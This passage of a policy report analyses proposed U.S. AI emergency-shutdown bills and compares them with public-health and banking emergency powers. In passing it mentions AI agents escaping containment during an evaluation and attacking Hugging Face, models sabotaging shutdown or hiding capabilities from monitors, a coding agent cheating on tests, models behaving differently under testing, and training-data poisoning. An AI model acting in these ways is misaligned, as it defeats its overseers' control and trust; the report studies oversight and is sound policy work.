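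The results are weak evidence about which capabilities matter most. The researchers assigned the scores themselves, nobody rated a capability more than twice, and the paper describes its numbers as illustrative. But its practical advice does not depend on them. It recommends naming a lead institution for each type of crisis now, and checking which contacts with developers, cloud companies and foreign regulators would work in an emergency. Wasil and colleagues similarly argued for plans and regular drills in 2024, but they also wanted governments to define triggers for activating the plans.

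Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave out triggers and acknowledge this as a limitation. A government with an excellent shutdown plan would still have to decide when to use it. Preparation lowers the alarm level, however, because a rehearsed measure works faster and disrupts less. In the illustrative example, if rehearsal raised the share of the loss averted from 10% to 50%, the $5 billion measure's alarm level would fall from 5% to 1%. Officials can also rehearse at probabilities far too low to justify an order, since a drill takes no models offline.

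## Writing the threshold into law: the bills before Congress

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in, members of the House introduced two bills that would let a cabinet secretary restrict or shut down an AI model. Neither bill requires a declared national emergency. The FRONTIER Act requires a finding that a model poses a grave enough risk, while the AI Kill Switch Act requires a finding that a certain kind of incident has already happened.

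### Catastrophic and imminent risk in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would require safety reports and audits from developers of frontier models. Section 8 contains the emergency power, which rests on the bill's definition of "catastrophic risk." In the text its sponsors posted, this is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

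- gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition would not cover thousands of small AI frauds, even though they could add up to $1 billion, because they are not a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, and it is unclear whether lost business does, so a week of grounded flights might cost airlines billions without meeting the test. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which presumably includes the military's lawful use of AI.

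Another exclusion covers information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. In June Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. That comparison would not have qualified for this exclusion. Anthropic could still have argued that help from a competitor's public model is "publicly available," so the two parts of the definition could support opposite conclusions.

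The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." In ordinary English, "imminent" describes harm that is about to happen, but a risk can be present for years before anything goes wrong. Read literally, the definition could apply from the day a model's training ends if the model can help with a biological weapon, even if nobody is trying to misuse it. A court might require more urgency, because another part of section 8 lets the secretary skip advance notice when the risk is too imminent to allow it. This implies that some imminent risks leave time for notice.

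### From a provisional order to a final one

Section 8 lets the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. The power over internal use matters because OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the July break-in. An order can apply to particular users or purposes, or only while specified safeguards are missing. In June officials could have used such a power to require a better filter for everyone, instead of barring foreign nationals.

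The secretary must put the finding in writing, with the facts and main reasons behind it. If the secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the department must also apply them in a technical assessment before the secretary makes the finding. But the bill does not require the secretary to publish methods, so the department could skip the assessment if there are none.

The order must identify the model, describe the conduct that creates the risk, set a timetable and state the conditions for lifting the order. If the developer could fix the problem, the order must also describe the fix. It covers fine-tuned and compressed versions of the model, as well as later models trained largely on its outputs. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but not strangers who have downloaded the weights.

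Every case begins with a provisional order:

1. **Day 0:** The secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves the order. The developer first gets notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing that the risk is too imminent.
2. **By day 3:** The secretary sends the order and its preliminary basis to four congressional committees.
3. **By day 10:** The developer may apply for an expedited hearing.
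4. **Within 30 days of the application:** The secretary holds the hearing and decides. The secretary must share all the information behind the order and has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it.
5. **By day 45:** The order lapses, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. To keep the restrictions, the secretary must first issue a final order with a full written finding.
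6. **90 days after the final order:** The restrictions end unless the secretary makes a new finding based on current facts. Each renewal can last up to 90 days, and the bill does not limit the number of renewals.

A developer that applies for a hearing on day 0 should have a decision by day 30, so the provisional order would end or become final by day 37. The secretary cannot then issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

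Until an order is final, courts can hear only claims that section 8 or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. Once it is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The court can set it aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under this deferential standard, judges examine the secretary's reasoning but do not decide for themselves how dangerous the model is.

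If the secretary withdraws a provisional order early, it might never face ordinary court review. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, within the 45-day limit. If Commerce had imposed them under this bill, the customer who sued on June 23 could have brought only a constitutional claim.

Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Willful violators also face fines of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison.

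### The only route, even for the president

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws could authorize such a restriction only if they expressly referred to section 8. An order issued any other way would be unenforceable, and a developer could sue over it.

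A president could still declare a national emergency over AI, but could not use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Defense Production Act to shut down a model on that ground. In practice, the criteria in section 8 would matter more than any criteria for a declaration.

The clause has a gap because whether it applies depends on why officials act. The June 12 letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models, and Commerce could call that an ordinary export-control concern. The clause applies if catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the reason, so a judge could look beyond the wording of a letter. But settling that in court could easily take longer than the 18 days the June restrictions lasted. The clause also does not stop the government from ordering a company to loosen a model's restrictions, as Hegseth threatened to do in February.

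### The 72-hour referral

The bill requires the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. The requirement applies to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The auditor can see unredacted records, and it must report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. The bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

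If the auditor determines that a model fails this test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. That period starts only when the auditor reaches its conclusion. The secretary then considers an emergency order but has no deadline for responding. Requiring the secretary to approve or refuse an order within a few days, with written reasons, would close this gap.

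Smaller frontier developers are subject to emergency orders too, but don't have to hire such an auditor. Like the largest companies, they must report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce within 72 hours. Unlike California's SB 53, the bill makes stolen weights and loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt. However, the bill doesn't require the under secretary to refer a report to the secretary as a possible emergency.

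The sponsors defend these tiers as deliberate. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, called the bill a targeted approach recognizing that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way." This is a good argument against expensive audits for small companies, but a weaker one against forwarding their incident reports, which would cost almost nothing.

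### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, gives the emergency power to the secretary of homeland security, who acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, makes it available to others, and earned at least $500 million from it the year before. The secretary must update these definitions every year.

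Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The bill recognizes four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down the system
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
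- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario," in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Before ordering action, the secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, and determine that a covered incident has occurred. The response must be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the request fails if the secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Penalties run up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and up to $2 million a day for other violations.

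The bill sets no end date for an order. It requires a report to Congress on each one, but with no deadline.

### Does the Kill Switch Act require harm?

Press accounts suggested that the government could act on risk alone. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described a power over models that the government "deems too dangerous," and Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) referred to "risky" models. The bill's supporters disagreed on the threshold. In Rep. Ted Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says the government could act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm," while Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says it could order a shutdown "when a serious incident occurs."

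Steinhauser's description is closer to the text, which requires a determination that an incident "has occurred." A dangerous capability is therefore not enough for an order. The words "credible risk" appear only in a part about the shutdown tools that companies must maintain.

But only one of the four kinds of incident requires deaths or financial losses, and the others need not even be serious. A coding agent that quietly cheats on its user's tests is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, which would count as a loss-of-control scenario. The requirement that responses be proportionate would have to keep officials from shutting down a model over something so minor.

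The bill's text fits neither the June order nor the July break-in well, though Rep. Ted Lieu says it addresses the problems behind both. In June nobody had publicly reported any of the bill's four kinds of incident involving Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The July break-in happened during an evaluation, and the bill excludes anything that occurs in "red-teaming or other structured testing." The department could reply that an attack on another company's real systems is no longer part of a test. The bill says red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, and OpenAI had lost control of this one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. Limiting the exclusion to behavior that stays inside the test environment would fix this.

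The two bills compare as follows:

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | Secretary of commerce | Secretary of homeland security |
| Who is covered | Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Companies earning at least $500 million from systems that used over $100 million of computing power |
| Trigger | A present or impending catastrophic risk | One of four kinds of incident has occurred |
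| Must anyone have been harmed? | No | Only for one of the four kinds |
| Must consult | The under secretary for AI security | The secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence |
| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | None |
| Maximum civil penalty for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Possibly, if officials found a material risk of harm on the required scale | No |
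| Hugging Face break-in, July | Possibly, on the same condition | Unclear, because it began in a test |

*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes a third bill, the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on September 18. It would require developers to give the NSA full access to their most powerful models before release, so that the agency could evaluate whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills does not mention any emergency power, but the tests could give a certifier some of the evidence needed for an order under section 8.

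### Problems with the wording

The FRONTIER Act does not specify how probable a "present or impending" risk must be. "Material" presumably excludes trivial risks, but one official could read it as a 1% chance and another as 20%. The secretary must also make the same finding for every measure, whether restricting a few users for a week or stopping all work on a model, although the milder measure is worth taking at a much lower probability.

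Congress could require the secretary to support an emergency order with a range for the probability of harm, an estimate of how much harm the order would prevent, and its likely cost. The auditors' standard already weighs probabilities, benefits and harms, and these estimates would give a court something definite to review. The case for vaguer wording is that early evidence rarely supports a precise figure and developers would challenge any number the secretary gave. But a court applying a deferential standard would be unlikely to reject a reasoned range because a developer preferred another one.

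The limit of 10^26 operations could become outdated quickly. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match the abilities of a model at the limit with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. Section 8 wouldn't cover these new models, even if they were just as dangerous. A developer couldn't avoid the limit by fine-tuning an existing model, since the bill counts both the original training and later changes, but could stay under it by training a smaller model from scratch on a larger model's outputs.

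The under secretary must review the limit at least every two years, but can only raise it. The bill requires the under secretary to take advances in algorithmic efficiency into account, which would usually be a reason to lower it. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the thresholds are meant to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. For the thresholds to do that, the under secretary would need the power to lower the limit as well as raise it.

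The Kill Switch Act's limit has a similar problem because it depends on the price of computing. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training a model with 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million, above the $100 million limit. At $1 an hour, the same training would cost about $69 million, and the Act would no longer cover the model. The secretary could correct this in the annual update, which can broaden or narrow the definition.

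Each bill gives one official the final say. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce must consult the under secretary, whom the secretary appoints, but does not need that person's agreement. The secretary also decides the outcome of the expedited hearing. The sponsors' summary emphasizes the checks on this power, including the burden of proof, the courts and the reports to Congress. These do limit a final order, but during the first 45 days the developer's main appeal is to the secretary, who issued the order. The Kill Switch Act requires consultation with two officials outside the department, but they cannot block an order either.

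If Congress wanted both bills, it would also have to make them consistent. The Kill Switch Act does not mention section 8, so the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause could block a homeland security order that rested largely on imminent catastrophic risk. The department might argue that its order was based on a past incident instead, a dispute that a cross-reference would prevent.

Some critics' objections go beyond the emergency power. The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, ARI (2026), the group Carson leads, joined other organizations in warning Congress not to eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards, and in asking for mandatory safety standards written by the government. The FRONTIER Act would partly meet that request, because the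 under secretary would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, but developers would still choose their own risk thresholds. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was also seeking changes, in the form of new language on containing models after the July break-in.

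### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act has six sponsors, three from each party, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced, with the Energy and Commerce Committee in the lead, and lists no later action as of early September. Subramanyam had hoped for a committee vote in September. On September 16, Trahan announced in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) that she and other members were still pressing House leaders to act. The official record likewise shows that the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced on July 23. Neither of these bills nor the American AI Security Act has become law.

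Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. They had not published a text by mid-September, so it was unclear how dangerous a model would have to be before the government could block it.

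The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and has to go through committee again. Democrats, who won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, will then decide which bills get hearings. Sponsors could also easily fix the wording when they reintroduce a bill, before a committee starts to bargain over it. The president would still have to sign the bill, including a clause limiting his own powers, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override a veto.

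## What to take from public health emergency declarations

The FRONTIER Act would let a cabinet secretary impose restrictions in response to a loosely defined risk and renew them every 90 days. Federal health law has worked in a similar way for more than two decades. Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act lets the secretary of health and human services determine that a public health emergency exists. A separate law on emergency medicines lets the secretary act before an emergency has begun. The World Health Organization (WHO) has its own procedure for international emergencies, and critics have accused it of acting both too quickly and too slowly.

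### Section 319: a loose test with mild powers

*Public Health Emergency Declaration Q&As*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), says that the secretary must determine, after consulting public health officials as necessary, either that a disease or disorder "presents" a public health emergency or that one "otherwise exists." This test is circular, and although the law gives significant outbreaks and bioterrorist attacks as examples, it requires no minimum number of cases or deaths and no particular probability. DomPrep, a publication on disaster preparedness, notes that such a broad definition leaves the choice to the department.

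Congress tightened the procedure in 2002 but did not change the definition. According to Counsel Stack's *Public health emergencies*, which reproduces the law's history, a determination now lapses after 90 days unless the secretary ends it sooner or renews it. The secretary must notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of each determination and each renewal. The secretary can renew a determination on the same facts, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require a new finding based on current facts.

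Health secretaries declare public health emergencies often, mostly for severe weather. All nine new determinations that ASPR lists for 2024 were for hurricanes. Since 2017, the nationwide health crises on the list have been the opioid crisis, COVID-19 and mpox. Successive secretaries have kept renewing the opioid emergency.

Such a vague test causes little trouble because the powers are mostly mild. The secretary can make grants, hire temporary staff and extend reporting deadlines, but cannot use the determination to close a drug company. Acting does little harm, so under the alarm-level rule a low probability is enough to justify it. Some of the broader powers also require a second decision. For example, the secretary can waive certain Medicare and medical privacy rules only if the president has also declared an emergency or disaster. An AI law that copied section 319's definition but added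 a power to shut down models would combine a vague test with much harsher measures.

The Stafford Act, the main disaster-relief law, has a slightly better definition. It defines an emergency as an occasion when the president determines that states and localities need federal help to protect lives, property or public health, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act*. The president still decides, but has to consider whether federal action would add anything to state and local efforts. Asking a similar question would have been useful during the November outages, when the usual emergency measures would have done little good.

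Health law also offers examples of how to gather evidence. In March 2020 Congress required every laboratory testing for COVID-19 to report its results to the secretary until the declared emergency ended. An AI law could likewise require developers to report the results of specified tests while a determination was in force. The secretary can also waive federal paperwork rules for voluntary data collection while still investigating whether a new threat will become an emergency. Officials investigating an AI model need to start collecting data similarly early, because most of the evidence they want will not exist when the first alert arrives.

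### Section 564: acting on "significant potential"

Section 564 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorize tests, drugs and vaccines that it has not approved, or new uses of approved ones. The health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify this. The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* gives four possible grounds for that declaration:

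- The secretary of homeland security finds a domestic emergency, or a significant potential for one, involving a heightened risk of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack.
- The secretary of defense finds a military emergency, or a significant potential for one, involving a heightened risk of certain attacks on American forces.
- The health secretary finds a public health emergency, or a significant potential for one, that affects or could affect national security or the health of Americans abroad.
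- The government has identified a material threat from such an agent that is serious enough to affect either of those.

Emergency use authorization is the closest precedent for acting on an AI capability before anyone has been hurt, because it can rest on a "significant potential" for an emergency. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Determinations to Support an Emergency Use Authorization* explains that the secretary once had to make a section 319 determination before the FDA could issue an authorization, but that the FDA can now issue one before an emergency occurs.

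Congress made that change in March 2013, and the secretary used it the next month. The Federal Register (2013) records a finding about H7N9, a bird flu virus detected in China. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had asked for permission to use new diagnostic tests so that the country could prepare. ASPR's *Determination of a Public Health Emergency* records another finding, about the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome.

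In July 2024 the secretary extended the H7N9 finding to all influenza A viruses "with pandemic potential" (ASPR, *Amended Determination of a Significant Potential for a Public Health Emergency*, 2024). That phrase describes what a virus could do, as a capability threshold does for an AI model. It also means officials don't need a new finding for each new strain. A finding about AI could similarly cover every model with a given ability, including later versions and competitors' models.

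H7N9 was already making people ill in China, so the 2013 finding did not rest on the virus's potential alone, which weakens it as a precedent. The material-threat ground is a closer match because it does not require an outbreak.

"Significant potential" can also cover a very low risk, because officials with a good reason to act will often stretch a loose phrase. In August 2025 the secretary used it for New World screwworm, a parasite that mainly attacks animals, in HHS's *Declaration of Emergency Pursuant to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2025). In a press release the next day, HHS (2025) described the risk to human health in the United States as very low. The secretary had a good practical reason to act, since the parasite was approaching the Mexican border and the FDA had no approved drug for it. But to help cattle, the secretary had to find a significant potential for a *public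 health* emergency.

Stretching it did little harm in that case because section 564 only gives permission, so farmers did not have to use the drugs. An order that takes a model offline burdens people who object to it, so "significant potential" would be a poor test for one. It would suit measures that only loosen rules. For instance, after a finding that AI had a significant potential to cause a hacking crisis, the government could waive purchasing rules so that hospitals and power companies could quickly get a restricted model to find flaws in their own systems.

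The second test is the more useful one to borrow. Even after the declaration, the FDA has to conclude that it is reasonable to believe the product may work, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. So although the finding about the threat is loose, each product still has to pass on its own. An AI law could likewise require a finding that each measure is likely to work, that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and that nothing milder would do. The FRONTIER Act relies on a single finding for mild and drastic measures alike, and adding this test would make up for that.

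Section 564 also gives the health secretary a 45-day deadline to decide whether to issue a declaration after the secretary of defense makes one of these findings. Other parts of the section are bad models for coercive powers. Its declarations have no fixed end date, and it commits decisions to the agencies' discretion, which leaves courts little to review.

### How the WHO reaches a decision

The International Health Regulations, a treaty, separate reporting an event from declaring an emergency. Each country first assesses events on its own territory using a flowchart in Annex 2. In the WHO flowchart, a few diseases always require a report, including a new subtype of human influenza and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). For most other events, officials answer four questions:

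1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO. The treaty text published by the Council of the EU sets a deadline of 24 hours after the assessment.

UNCTAD's *PHEIC* quotes the definition of a "public health emergency of international concern": an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The WHO's director-general convenes a committee of outside experts and considers its advice, but makes the decision alone. A declaration lets the director-general issue temporary recommendations, which governments are not required to follow.

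A higher level, the "pandemic emergency," has existed since September 19, 2025. Its conditions include a threat of spread across borders and a threat to the capacity of health systems, according to MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025). The United States rejected the amendments that created it.

### Four WHO decisions

| Outbreak | Reported cases at an earlier date | Reported cases at the declaration | Committee's advice |
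|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | – | Fewer than 30 confirmed, with hundreds more suspected in Mexico (April 25) | Declare |
| Ebola, 2014 | 49 (late March) | 1,711, including 932 deaths (August 8) | Declare |
| COVID-19, 2020 | 581 (January 23) | About 7,800 (January 30) | Split, then declare |
| Mpox, 2022 | 3,040 (June 23) | More than 16,000 (July 23) | Do not declare, then 9 to 6 against |

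In 2009, the WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared an emergency over influenza when very few cases had been confirmed. Most of the criticism concerned her later decision, on June 11, to move to the top level of the WHO's separate pandemic scale, which activated contracts that several European governments had signed to buy vaccine. Most people who caught the virus had a mild illness, and governments were left with unused vaccine. Critics also objected that the WHO had kept most of its advisers' names secret.

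The threat was real, though. A study led by American government scientists later estimated that it caused roughly 150,000 to 575,000 deaths in the first year. The dispute was about whether it was serious enough, and the WHO's scale could not settle that because it measured how far a virus had spread, not how ill it made people. An AI scale could have the same defect if it counted how many models had crossed a threshold without measuring how much harm they could do. The vaccine contracts also show the risk of letting an alarm automatically trigger an expensive measure.

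Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak in March 2014. In June, Doctors Without Borders warned that the epidemic was out of control, but WHO Director-General Margaret Chan did not declare an emergency until August. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press showed that senior WHO officials worried a declaration could anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. A panel of outside experts later judged the delay unjustifiable. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. The officials were right that a declaration can do harm, but they gave too little weight to the danger of waiting.

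The WHO's emergency committee on COVID-19 met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and split almost evenly over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. Several members thought it was too early, partly because their only choices were a full emergency or nothing, and the committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited a week before declaring the emergency. By then, reported cases had risen more than thirteenfold, although some of that increase came from wider testing.

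The delay after the declaration probably did more harm than the lost week before it. The American health secretary made a section 319 determination on January 31, but many governments did little until March. An independent panel later criticized countries for waiting to see what would happen after the declaration. Like the color-coded terrorism scale, the declaration did not commit anyone to a particular action. The 2020 committee had asked for a level below the existing emergency, but the new pandemic level sits above it.

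In June 2022, the World Health Organization's emergency committee advised against declaring mpox an emergency, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus agreed. In July a majority of the committee still opposed a declaration, but Tedros made one, the first time a director-general had done so without the committee's support. Opponents noted that few people had died and that cases were concentrated among men who have sex with men. Supporters saw a chance to stop the virus before it became established in new countries. The United States declared its own emergency on August 4. Cases soon began to fall, but vaccination and changes in behavior also contributed, so it is hard to know how much the declaration helped.

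No single waiting period between meetings suits every threat. Reported COVID-19 cases doubled about every two days between the committee's two meetings, while mpox cases doubled about every 12 or 13 days. Mpox cases doubled a little over twice during a month's wait, but at January's rate COVID-19 cases would have doubled about 16 times. A body that reviews AI threats would need to schedule its next meeting according to how quickly the situation could change.

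### The four questions in AI terms

Three of the WHO's questions translate fairly well. The table applies them to the events of 2026.

| Question for AI | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Hugging Face break-in, July | Technology outages, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model or event caused serious harm, or could it soon? | Disputed | Not judging by the damage done | Yes |
| Is it unusual or unexpected, compared with other models or the developer's own predictions? | Yes for the underlying model, disputed for the jailbreak | Yes | Yes, as a cluster |
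| Could the weights, the system or a way past its safeguards spread beyond the developer's control? | Possibly, if officials were right about foreign access | Yes | No sign of it |

July and November would clearly meet a standard of two yes answers, and June probably would. That standard would be far too broad for declaring an emergency, since it includes outages that officials did not attribute to AI, but it works well for deciding when to notify the government. The WHO's flowchart also covers events with unknown causes, because finding the cause is one reason to report them.

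Under this test, officials would also have learned of the problem well before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, OpenAI's team saw something that was both unexpected and a failure of containment, and the company would have had to report it within 24 hours of assessing it.

The fourth question, about travel and trade restrictions, does not measure danger. Its AI equivalent would be whether other countries might block a developer's products, which has little bearing on a national emergency. But the threat of restrictions can discourage reporting. A country that discloses an outbreak risks travel bans, and a developer that discloses a dangerous flaw risks an order like the one in June. A reporting law could reduce the incentive to hide problems by promising that a prompt report would not itself lead to a penalty.

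Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, modeled their immediate triggers, such as stolen model weights, partly on the short list of diseases that countries must always report. Their case for acting early holds only when there is little time to intervene, no single party can see the whole path to harm, and severe and irreversible harm is likely without action. The last condition is hard to meet. For example, a stolen model that could help make a weapon might meet the other two without making an attack likely.

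### Where the comparison breaks down

Outsiders can check an outbreak because doctors see patients and laboratories in other countries can test samples. In April 2009, for example, a Canadian laboratory confirmed Mexico's first cases of H1N1 swine flu. A model's abilities are much harder to check from outside, especially when the developer has not released it. Gomez and colleagues call this problem "detection asymmetry": developers hold nearly all the early evidence for most kinds of AI incident but have the least incentive to report it.

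The difference is one of degree, because governments hide outbreaks too. The health regulations therefore let the WHO use unofficial reports and ask a country to verify them, with a first reply due within 24 hours. A similar rule would have helped on July 16, when nobody yet knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. Asking every leading developer whether the agents were theirs, with an answer due the next day, might not have identified the agents at once, but it would have prompted OpenAI to look sooner.

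Some AI harms can be detected only from outside the company that developed the system. Gomez and colleagues describe how a Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation where AI developers would collect training data. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the campaign, which developers' records alone would not have revealed. A system for monitoring AI harms would therefore need several kinds of sources, as disease surveillance does.

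Waiting also gives officials less information about a dangerous AI model than about an outbreak. During an outbreak, each day brings new cases, which epidemiologists can use to estimate how fast the disease is spreading and how often it kills. A model sitting on a company's servers produces no such data, so officials who wait a week learn very little unless someone spends that week testing it. A decision to wait should therefore come with an order for specific tests.

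AI threats do not always follow the course of an epidemic. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes six phases for a type of AI incident, each with its own policy measures. An incident type can return to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working. Jailbreaks fit this pattern, since a filter may work for months and then fail in a day when someone finds a way around it. A falling number of incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a falling number of infections in a population that has become immune.

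Continuing harms, such as chatbots worsening some users' mental illness, need a different tool from an emergency declaration. Gomez and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which accept a normal level of fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed it. AI regulators could respond to an abnormal rise in harm. Developers would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on overlapping but different problems, so nobody can add them up or use them to establish a normal level.

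The last difference is that an AI threat may involve an opponent. A virus does not respond to a published threshold, but a thief can hide, a developer can train a model to score just below the limit, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Health law does account for deliberate attacks, which is why section 564 lets the secretaries of homeland security and defense make their own findings. But officials rarely know anyone's intentions at first. Partly for this reason, Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria. They also noted that the WHO's rules apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

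Intent matters more once officials start to respond. A public warning about an outbreak mostly helps people protect themselves, but one that describes a flaw in a model's safeguards also helps attackers find it. The developer may therefore need time to fix the flaw before officials publish the details.

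## What to take from financial systemic-risk determinations

Emergency powers in American financial law resemble an AI emergency order more than most health-law powers do, because officials make findings about a named company and may have only a weekend to do it. Several bodies must agree before the Treasury secretary can use these powers. Officials used one of them, the systemic risk exception, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023.

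### The systemic risk exception

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits up to $250,000. When a bank fails, the FDIC takes it over and normally has to choose the method that costs its insurance fund least. This least-cost rule bars it from protecting deposits above the limit if doing so would increase the fund's losses. Congress imposed the rule in 1991, after regulators had made a banking crisis more expensive by letting troubled banks stay open.

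The same law created an exception, in section 1823 of Title 12, that lets the FDIC set the rule aside if the Treasury secretary determines that following it would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that other action would avoid or reduce the harm. Before the secretary can make this determination, two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board must recommend it in writing, and the secretary must consult the president. Afterwards, the secretary has three days to notify two congressional committees, and the FDIC must recover any loss by charging the banking industry. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, must review every determination.

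Requiring several bodies to agree did not stop officials from stretching the exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) counts six uses, five of them in the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. None of those five involved a bank that the FDIC had taken over, and two supported programs open to every bank, including healthy ones. Regulators invoked the exception for Bank of America because they anticipated market pressure, but never completed the planned guarantee. In 2010 Congress limited the exception to failed banks that the FDIC has already taken over, so officials can no longer use it on a forecast alone.

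### The weekend of March 10 to 12, 2023

California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank, the country's 16th largest, on Friday, March 10. About 88% of its deposits were uninsured, and many belonged to businesses that needed the money to pay their staff.

GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) reports that staff at the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and a third bank regulator then collected real-time figures on withdrawals and cash from the banks they supervised, and that FDIC examiners kept in frequent contact with the banks that looked weakest. It also reports that Treasury staff learned that runs had started at other banks.

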